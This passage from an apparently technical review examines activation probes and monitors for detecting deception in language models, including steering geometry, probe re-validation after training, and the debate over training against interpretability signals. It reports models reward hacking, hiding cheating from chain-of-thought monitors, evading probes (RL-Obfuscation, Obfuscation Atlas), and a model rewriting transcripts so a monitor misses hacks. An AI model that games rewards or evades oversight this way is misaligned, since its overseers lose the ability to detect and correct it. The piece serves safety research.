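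Smaller spaces also make the covariance easier to estimate. For 4,096 dimensions, Σ has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and an estimate from a few hundred prompts, a common amount of data for a probe, can't be inverted. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) includes a version of the distance that uses only the top principal components. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) instead divides each dimension by its own standard deviation and ignores correlations. It applies this to the change in activations from one layer to the next, and reports that the clearest anomalies appear in dimensions that normally vary little. Keeping only the top components could discard those dimensions. But a distance that ignores correlations can miss unusual combinations of values. In the two-entry example, it would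 give both the common combination (1.5, 1.5) and the unusual one (1.5, −1.5) a D² of 4.5.

Distance is still useful when inputs are obviously unusual. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) added Mahalanobis and perplexity tests to safety classifiers, which raised average recall by 7 percentage points. The Mahalanobis test helped most on the datasets whose activations lay furthest from the line between typical safe and unsafe examples.

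### Steered activations that no prompt produces

Steering can produce activations that are abnormal in a stricter sense. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that a steered activation is almost surely one that no prompt produces in the same model.

The proof relies on there being only finitely many prompts up to a given length, each producing one point in a continuous space. For any two prompts, the gap between the steered activation of one and the natural activation of the other is a very smooth function of the model's weights, of a kind that is zero either everywhere or only on a set with no volume. Mishra and colleagues construct weights for which the gap isn't zero, which rules out the first case. If the weights start from random values, the chance of an exact match is then zero, and ordinary training doesn't change this. The result covers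 vectors made from a difference of means. Someone could choose a vector that forces a match at one token, but the activations would almost surely differ at the next.

The lack of an exact match among natural activations is a weak criterion for abnormality. Adding a vector of length 10⁻¹² would also produce an activation that no prompt matches exactly, without affecting any probe. The theorem doesn't give the distance to the nearest natural activation, and it doesn't account for rounding on real computers.

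Mishra and colleagues tested two kinds of steering, one that suppresses refusals and one that adds an "evil" persona, on three models with at most about a billion parameters. At each position, they searched the whole vocabulary for the token whose activation came closest to the one being tested. With natural activations, the search recovered the prompt. With steered activations, it found no match even for the first token, though the closest tokens usually spelled out the original prompt, even when the steering was strong. Steering had moved the activations away from those of the original prompt without bringing them close to those of any other prompt.

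Prompting may work differently from steering inside the model, even when both produce similar behavior. In one test, Mishra and colleagues put up to 64 examples of harmful requests and compliant answers before a new request. With 32 or more examples, the model often complied, but its activations were further from the steered ones than with no examples. Steering also succeeded on 91% of harmful requests to a version of Llama 3 8B that its developers had trained to resist internal perturbations, while a simple attack that made the model's answer begin with "Here" never succeeded. So a probe that fails on steered activations might still work on every prompt a user could write.

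### Effective steering vectors can be very large

In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) compared steering with the natural change a model makes on its own. They gave each model ten worked examples of a task, either with the right answers or with the same answers shuffled. They defined the natural change as the difference between the activations in these two cases, at one layer and the final token. They then tried to use steering to restore the right behavior on the shuffled prompts.

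They measured each effect as a share of what they gained by copying in the natural activations at that layer and every later one:

| | Qwen, present to past tense | Llama, English to Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Typical length of the natural change | 2.74 | 0.78 |
| Length of the steering vector | 210.80 | 20.22 |
| Ratio | 77 | 26 |
| Effect at full length | 54% | 82% |
| Effect when scaled to the natural length | 0.7% | 1.7% |
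| Effect of copying the natural activation at one layer | 1.4% | −1.5% |

The steering therefore did not work by recreating the activation the model normally has when it performs the task. In Qwen, the effect was not specific to the intended direction either. Three other meaningful directions of the same length had larger effects than the intended one, at 61% to 67%, while a random direction had an effect of 17.5%. In Llama, no other direction had an effect above 8.5%.

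These ratios compare ordinary lengths, so they aren't Mahalanobis distances. As a rough guide, if the natural change were one standard deviation, a vector 26 times as long would add 676 to D², which is more than seven times the standard deviation of D² in 4,096 dimensions. A vector 77 times as long would add 5,929. A single activation would then be an obvious outlier, unlike one that crosses a probe's threshold after a shift of four standard deviations. Shih and colleagues tested only one layer and one task per model, and chose them because steering worked well there, so other settings could need smaller vectors.

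Very large pushes may also damage a model's general ability. In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) varied the strength of steering vectors and of weight updates on two models. They estimated how likely each model was to give a coherent answer to the task, whatever attitude the answer expressed. This likelihood was highest near zero strength and fell as the strength grew in either direction. They attribute the fall to activations leaving their usual region, but their evidence is indirect, since it rests on how well curves based on this idea fit the results. Such damage could explain why steering in a random direction lowered the arithmetic model's accuracy.

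### Harmless and pernicious shifts

The effect of an abnormal activation depends on the computation that uses it. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, found that three common ways of editing activations all moved them away from their natural distribution. They call such a shift harmless if it doesn't affect later computation. For example, if a layer multiplies activations by a matrix W, adding a vector v with Wv = 0 doesn't change the result. They call a shift pernicious if it activates parts of the network that are inactive on natural activations, or if it changes behavior only in some contexts.

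In one of their small examples, a network adds up the outputs of several units and outputs class A if the total is above zero. One unit computes h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄ and outputs zero if the result is negative. The natural activations for class A are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and those for class B are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The unit outputs zero for all four. Adding the difference between the class means, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to the class B activation (0, 0, 1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The unit now outputs 0.5, and the network outputs class A. The whole effect comes from a unit that is inactive for natural class A activations, so a researcher would be wrong to conclude that the vector had recreated the network's usual evidence for class A.

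They then extend the network with a signal from the context. When this signal is 0, the edited activation still leads to class A. When it is 0.8, the network outputs a third class, which it would not do at 0.8 without the edit. Testing the edit only with the signal at 0 would not reveal this.

Grant and colleagues stress that whether a shift is harmful depends on the claim a researcher wants to make. The same shift can also make a probe fail without harming the model, or the reverse, because the two may read different directions, and this doesn't depend on how unusual the activation is.

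### Steering along natural activations

Steered activations look abnormal partly because steering moves them in a straight line. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. They averaged the activations for each correct answer, and the seven averages formed a ring with the days in order. They then fitted a smooth curve through the averages and compared moving activations from one day to another along the curve with moving them straight across.

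Moving along the curve took the model's answer through the days in between. Moving along the straight path made probability jump between days that aren't neighbors, and near the middle an unrelated word was sometimes more likely than any day. Across weekdays, months, letters and ages, outputs along the curve were on average 2.8 times closer to the model's natural outputs than those along the straight path.

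The ring also shows a weakness of Mahalanobis distance. Suppose natural activations are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1. Their mean is the center, and each coordinate has a variance of 1/2, so every natural activation has a D² of 2. The center has a D² of 0, the lowest possible value, although no natural activation is near it. A straight path between opposite points on the circle passes through the center, so D² is lowest where the path is farthest from the natural activations. The chi-squared test assumes a single cloud that is densest in the middle, which is a poor description of a curved set.

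Fitting a curve requires knowing a concept's structure in advance, such as the order of the weekdays, and nobody knows the structure of deception that well. As a more general remedy, Grant and colleagues trained an activation-editing method with an added penalty that pulled each edited activation toward the average of natural activations with the intended properties. In a 7-billion-parameter model, a small penalty made the edited activations more natural without making the edits less accurate. They caution that smaller shifts away from natural activations can still activate hidden parts of a network.

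### When training changes what is natural

The steering results apply to a model with fixed weights. Training changes the weights, which changes the set of activations that prompts can produce. If a prompt produces an activation in the trained model, that activation is natural for the model, however far it has moved. It may still be abnormal for a frozen probe, which was trained on activations from the old weights.

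Xu and colleagues describe steering and weight updates with one formula. If a layer turns its input x into Wx + b, changing the weights adds

ΔW·x + Δb

to the output. A steering vector supplies only Δb, which is the same for every input. The term ΔW·x depends on the input, so training can move deceptive answers and leave honest ones where they were. Training can also adjust later layers to suit the new activations. A steered model often becomes incoherent when its activations move too far, but a trained model may stay fluent after an equally large move, so coherent answers are no evidence that its activations are still within the probe's range.

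The reference set determines what the distance measures. If μ and Σ come from the original model, a large distance shows that the activations have moved, but not whether the movement affects the probe. If μ and Σ are recomputed on the trained model, and training has moved all activations by one of the invertible maps described earlier, the distances are the same as before training, even if a frozen probe has lost all its accuracy.

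## How can a probe be checked after training, and should probes be used in training at all?

Checking whether a probe still works after training requires labeled outputs. Measuring how far the model's activations have moved can show that training changed them, but not whether the probe is still accurate. If a deception probe raises fewer flags after training, the model may have become more honest, or the probe may have stopped detecting its lies.

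### A test procedure

The test uses outputs that the trained model wrote, because those are what the probe will have to judge. It has six steps:

1. Confirm that the activations come from the trained model.
2. Label a random sample of current outputs without looking at the probe's scores.
3. Measure the old probe's AUROC, and its recall and false-positive rate at the old threshold.
4. Choose a new threshold on half of the sample and measure recall on the other half.
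5. Fit a new probe to the first half and test it on the second, keeping all answers to the same prompt in the same half.
6. Run the sampled text through the original model and score those activations with the old probe.

A small experiment posted online in 2026 shows why step 1 is needed. Two probes each gave the same scores at four stages of training because the software had failed to load the trained weights. It gave no error message, so the experimenter had been testing the original model every time. Comparing the original and trained models' raw output scores on one input reveals this mistake. The largest difference was zero before the fix and 0.65 after it.

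The sample size depends on the number of positives, such as deceptive answers. Estimating a recall r to within a margin m, with 95% confidence, takes about

n = 1.96² · r(1 − r)/m²

positives. For a recall near 95% and a margin of two percentage points, that is 3.84 × 0.0475/0.0004, or about 456. If recall has fallen to 50%, the same margin takes about 2,400. The formula assumes independent examples, so several answers to one prompt count for less than the same number of answers to different prompts.

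If 1% of outputs are deceptive, finding 456 deceptive ones means labeling about 45,600 outputs. Labeling only the outputs that the probe flags would take much less work, but it wouldn't show what the probe misses. A compromise is to sample high-scoring outputs more heavily and correct for this by counting an output with a 1 in 50 chance of selection as 50 outputs. The estimate is noisy, because a single deceptive output in the low-scoring sample can change it a lot.

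Each cause of failure tends to leave its own pattern:

| Likely cause | Old probe's AUROC | Old probe with a new threshold | New linear probe | Old probe on the original model, same text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All activations shifted together (translation) | Unchanged | Works again | Works | Works |
| The concept direction rotated | Lower | Still poor | Works | Works |
| A confound stopped tracking the property | Lower, sometimes below 0.5 | Still poor | Works if the activations hold better evidence | Fails |
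| The linear signal is gone | Near 0.5 | Still poor | Fails | Often works |

The last column separates changes in the text from changes in the activations. If the old probe fails even on the original model's activations, the trained model has started writing text that the probe misclassifies. If the probe fails only on the trained model's activations, training has changed the activations for the same text.

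A real failure can have more than one of these causes. For example, a shift in only the deceptive answers can look like a rotation or a lost signal. A nonlinear probe may still work where a new linear probe fails.

The result of checking a model with a new probe can depend on the labeled data used to fit the probe. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* (2026), a review of research on training with model internals, describes an example from *The Obfuscation Atlas* by Taufeeque and colleagues. They trained models to write Python functions and let the models see the test that would score them. Because of a penalty on length, hardcoding the expected answer gave a higher reward than solving the problem. The AUROC of general deception probes, which were fitted to other kinds of data, fell from about 0.99 to between 0.38 and 0.66, even when the probes were fitted after the training.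 A new probe fitted to examples of hardcoding had an AUROC of 1.00.

A developer who refitted only on the old kind of data would have wrongly concluded that a probe could no longer detect the cheating. Taufeeque and colleagues infer that the models had come to represent hardcoding as honest. The share of responses that called hardcoding acceptable rose from 10–40% to 45–65%. If this inference is right, the deception probe may still have tracked something like insincerity, but the developer needed a probe for cheating.

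### What a new probe can't show

Labelers are likely to miss the behavior that a model hides. Suppose a sample contains 100 deceptive answers and the labelers recognize 60 of them. The old probe catches 57 of those 60 but only 10 of the other 40, so its measured recall is 95% while its true recall is 67%. The 40 unrecognized lies are also labeled honest, so a new probe trained on this sample learns to score similar lies as honest.

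Developers can partly avoid this problem by planting cases whose labels they already know. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes such a test of a monitor that checks training transcripts, though this monitor is not a probe. For about 90% of a set of known reward hacks, the monitor detected the hack often enough for Anthropic to rate it a severe issue. Anthropic then had its model Claude Mythos Preview rewrite the transcripts to make detected hacks less conspicuous. A single rewrite was never enough to bring a hack below the severe level, but with up to 50 attempts and access to the monitor's reasoning, the model got about 40% of the hacks below it. A similar test would show how well a probe withstands repeated attempts to evade it, but only for kinds of misbehavior that the developer thought to plant.

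Even with perfect labels, a new probe's success shows only that a probe trained on fresh examples can detect the property now. The old probe may have been missing lies for months, and any outputs it cleared in that time would need checking again.

A new probe may also detect something that is already obvious from the text. In another small experiment from 2026, a half-billion-parameter model learned arithmetic from a faulty checker that also accepted one wrong answer. The prompt gave that answer as a hint, and the model learned to copy it. A linear probe separated copied answers from honest ones with an AUROC of 0.998, but checking whether the answer matched the hint was right every time, and the size of the answer alone gave an AUROC of 0.98. Just before the model began to write, the probe scored only 0.565, so it gave almost no advance warning.

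The experimenter then changed the checker to require several lines of working, hoping that the model would learn to disguise its cheating. The model solved the problems honestly instead, so the experiment never tested a probe on disguised cheating, where it would be most useful. The comparison with a text-only classifier trained on the same labels is still worth copying, because it shows how much the activations add. The perfect score for detecting hardcoded Python needs the same check, because hardcoding is often visible in the code.

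The experiment with the loading error shows how easily people can overinterpret a refit. After fixing the error, the experimenter studied a 27-billion-parameter model trained with DPO to prefer answers that two probes scored as less fabricated and better reasoned. The old probes' AUROCs stayed near 0.50 and 0.34. A new probe's AUROC rose from 0.472 to 0.528 over 200 training steps, and the experimenter concluded that the model had learned something in a direction the old probes didn't read.

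That conclusion is too strong. An AUROC of 0.528 is barely better than guessing, and it would be two standard errors above 0.5 only with about 850 examples of each class. The new probe also failed before any training, so the old probes had no readable signal to lose on this test. Running the whole procedure on the original model first would have shown this.

### The case for training only on outputs

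Training against a probe makes the probe less useful as a test, and people disagree about whether developers should therefore avoid it. In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) argues that they should. He says developers should train only on a model's output, not on what probes or other interpretability techniques show about how the model produced it. People rely on these techniques to detect misbehavior, and he argues that a model trained on the results learns to defeat them.

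The evidence behind that post came from reasoning text, not activations. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI used one language model to monitor another's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting, for signs of cheating on programming tasks. When they added the monitor's judgment to the reward, light training produced a more capable agent that cheated no more than the baseline. With further training, the agent kept cheating but stopped revealing it in its reasoning. Mowshowitz says this happened later because fooling a monitor earns the most reward but is harder to discover than behaving well.

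This view predicts good early results, followed by a detector that stops flagging the behavior while the behavior continues. The arithmetic model rewarded for its probe score fits this prediction well, as do the models trained against frozen probes. Goodfire's hallucination study fits less well because its probes still worked after training, although the reward came from a fixed copy of the model. Libon and colleagues' brief training runs also count against the prediction that developers will rapidly lose the ability to see inside the model, since new probes could still detect the property afterward.

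Mowshowitz extends the warning to indirect pressure. If developers fix only the loopholes that a monitor finds, they may push the model toward loopholes the monitor can't find. *When should we train against a scheming monitor?* illustrates the concern with a simple calculation. Suppose training produces an aligned model 50% of the time, a misaligned model that the monitor catches 45% of the time, and a misaligned model that it misses 5% of the time. If further training only filters out what the monitor catches, the chance of an aligned model rises to 0.50/0.55, or 91%, and the chance of an undetected misaligned one rises to 9%.

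Discarding flagged models and starting over until one passes gives the same percentages, even though no model trains on the monitor's score. The outcome is better if training changes models' goals instead of only filtering models. If training made every detectably misaligned model aligned, the chances would be 95% and 5%. The argument therefore depends on how training generalizes, which the filtering calculation leaves out.

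Training only on outputs doesn't fully protect a monitor either. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (2026) shows that a model trained to write safe-looking outputs can start to write safe-looking reasoning too. One reason is that the model generalizes from its outputs to its reasoning. Another is that safe-looking reasoning makes a safe-looking output more likely, so rewarding the output reinforces the reasoning. Taufeeque and colleagues found a similar problem with activations. Their general deception probes also failed in training runs without a probe penalty.

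### The case for treating it as an empirical question

In a February 2026 post, Nanda defends research on using model internals in training but leaves open whether developers should do this with their most capable models. Nanda argues that all alignment training optimizes some proxy, and that there is no reason in principle to accept outputs as proxies but not activations. Some goals may be easier to specify using internals, such as whether a model behaved well for the right reasons or only because it knew someone was watching. Training against one linear probe may also break it without breaking nonlinear probes or probes for other concepts.

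One reply to the post said the disagreement was about whether developers need to keep a detector out of training. A developer who trains on behavior can still check the reasoning text, and one who trains on the reasoning text can still check the activations, but one who trains on activations may have nothing more internal to check. The commenter also worried that companies would assume a useful technique was safe until somebody proved otherwise. Nanda answered that other researchers could easily test whether it was safe. He also doubted that interpretability was reliable enough yet to be the final check, because no existing lie detector seemed trustworthy.

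Nanda expects a probe to survive more often when the model has an easy, honest way to earn its reward, because the probe then only has to be harder to defeat than the honest behavior is to learn. The review of training with internals reports results both with and without such an honest option. In Taufeeque and colleagues' experiments, where the models could find honest solutions, stronger probe and KL penalties made honest models much more likely. With strong enough penalties, those models passed all the tests as often as models trained with no incentive to cheat. This held for all four models they tried.

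In *RL-Obfuscation*, Gupta and Jenner rewarded models for harmful text that a probe failed to flag, so the models could not earn the reward by behaving honestly. The models learned to evade probes that score individual tokens, but attention probes and probes that use the highest score in a text remained effective. About 30% of the evasion remained when the researchers ran identical text through the original and trained models, so part of it came from changes in the activations.

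Strong penalties don't reliably produce honesty. In Wong and colleagues' experiments, the strongest penalty often produced incorrect answers with low probe scores. But in an earlier experiment by the same group in 2025, a probe penalty eliminated cheating in every run, even though the probe was only about 80% accurate during training. Because the group's results differ so much, they are better support for Nanda's call for more research than for any general rule.

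Nanda also predicts that refitting a probe throughout training is more dangerous than leaving it frozen, but changes behavior more effectively. A frozen probe penalizes one direction, while repeated refitting penalizes every direction that a probe can use to detect the property. Libon and colleagues' results clearly support the prediction about behavior. They don't support the prediction that refitting makes the property harder for probes to detect, but Nanda expects that damage to come eventually, and their runs were too short to rule it out. Taufeeque and colleagues found that periodic refitting made little difference to how often models became honest, so the advantage in changing behavior may also depend on the setting.

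### Byrnes's conditional defense

Byrnes (2026), in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, agrees with Mowshowitz's objection to the straightforward version of this training for language models, unless interpretability becomes complete enough to detect all bad reasoning. But Byrnes thinks the human brain does something similar without the most obvious failure. People feel bad when they believe a friend is suffering, even if the friend is far away, so the brain's reward depends on activity inside its learned model of the world.

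In Byrnes's account, this works because beliefs and desires are separate. Beliefs change to improve predictions, while reward changes only desires, which act roughly like a linear score applied to beliefs. If a probe reads the beliefs and its output affects the reward, the reward creates no direct pressure to make the beliefs unreadable. A language model has no such division, because reward can change the same weights that produce the activations.

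Byrnes added in a February 2026 correction that separation stops reward from directly creating a hidden plan, but not from selecting one that already exists. For example, the beliefs might already include two plans for deceiving someone, only one of which triggers the probe. If the system happens to try the other plan, the reward will reinforce it.

Ordinary reinforcement learning has a weaker form of this separation. Let π_θ(y) be the probability that a model with weights θ writes the text y, and let R_θ(y) be the reward, which depends on θ because the probe reads the model's own activations. The gradient of the expected reward is

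E[R_θ(y) · ∇log π_θ(y)] + E[∇R_θ(y)].

The left term makes highly rewarded text more likely. The right term changes the activations for the same text to earn a better score. Standard policy-gradient methods leave out the right term, and Taufeeque and colleagues prove that these methods therefore put no direct pressure on activations to fool the probe. Activations can still change as a side effect, since the same weights produce both the text and the activations. Gupta and Jenner found 30% of the evasion for identical text, so this side effect can matter.

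Byrnes's proposal implies that a probe will stay accurate on the same text if the reward can't alter the representations the probe reads, but the model may still learn to produce text that the probe misses. Goodfire's use of a fixed copy of Gemma is the closest test so far, but the copy processed only finished text, so it isn't the kind of belief system Byrnes describes. A commenter suggested applying probe-based updates only to the weights responsible for desires. Nobody has shown that a language model has such weights, or that training could create them without making the model less capable.

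### Keeping some measures out of training

A less strict rule is to train on some measures and reserve others for testing. The 2026 review credits this rule to the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and adds that the reserved measures must not miss the same cases as those used in training. If two probes each miss 5% of deceptive answers and their errors are independent, only 0.25% of deceptive answers get past both. But if they miss the same answers, the second probe adds nothing, even though it was never used in training. Optimization can also make two probes fail together even if their errors looked independent on ordinary data, so developers need to check the correlation again after training.

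Anthropic describes a similar division in its April 2026 report. It holds out its outermost oversight, which includes monitoring and audits, as a test set. When staff find a problem through that oversight, they build a small separate evaluation to compare possible fixes, then train on data from a third source. The company acknowledges that monitoring results still influence training indirectly.

### What developers say they do

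Anthropic also states that it does not train against monitoring based on activations or chains of thought, with two exceptions for Mythos Preview, neither of which involved probe scores. Filters with access to chains of thought selected some of the model's training examples, and a technical error exposed chains of thought to the reward code in about 8% of reinforcement-learning episodes.

The error had also affected two earlier models. The AI safety organization Redwood Research argues in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* that Anthropic should have changed its development process once it noticed such a mistake. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's August 2026 risk report again discusses reasoning exposed to grading. A policy against training on probe scores could fail in the same way if developers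 accidentally gave a reward program access to the scores.

In Baker and colleagues' paper, OpenAI recommends avoiding strong optimization pressure on the reasoning text of frontier models. That recommendation doesn't address activations. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both published designs for probes that screen live traffic for misuse, according to *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026). Such screening doesn't require training the model on the probe's score.

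Goodfire openly trains on model internals. Two of its staff, interviewed in The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, present the company's hallucination probe as both a way to steer a running model and a source of reward. In July 2026, Goodfire announced a private beta of Silico, a platform for training language models, along with a reproduction of the hallucination method. Nanda had argued in February that frontier developers were unlikely to adopt such methods soon, because changing their training systems would be too much trouble without a large benefit. A commenter disagreed, estimating that the engineering would take a few days at most.
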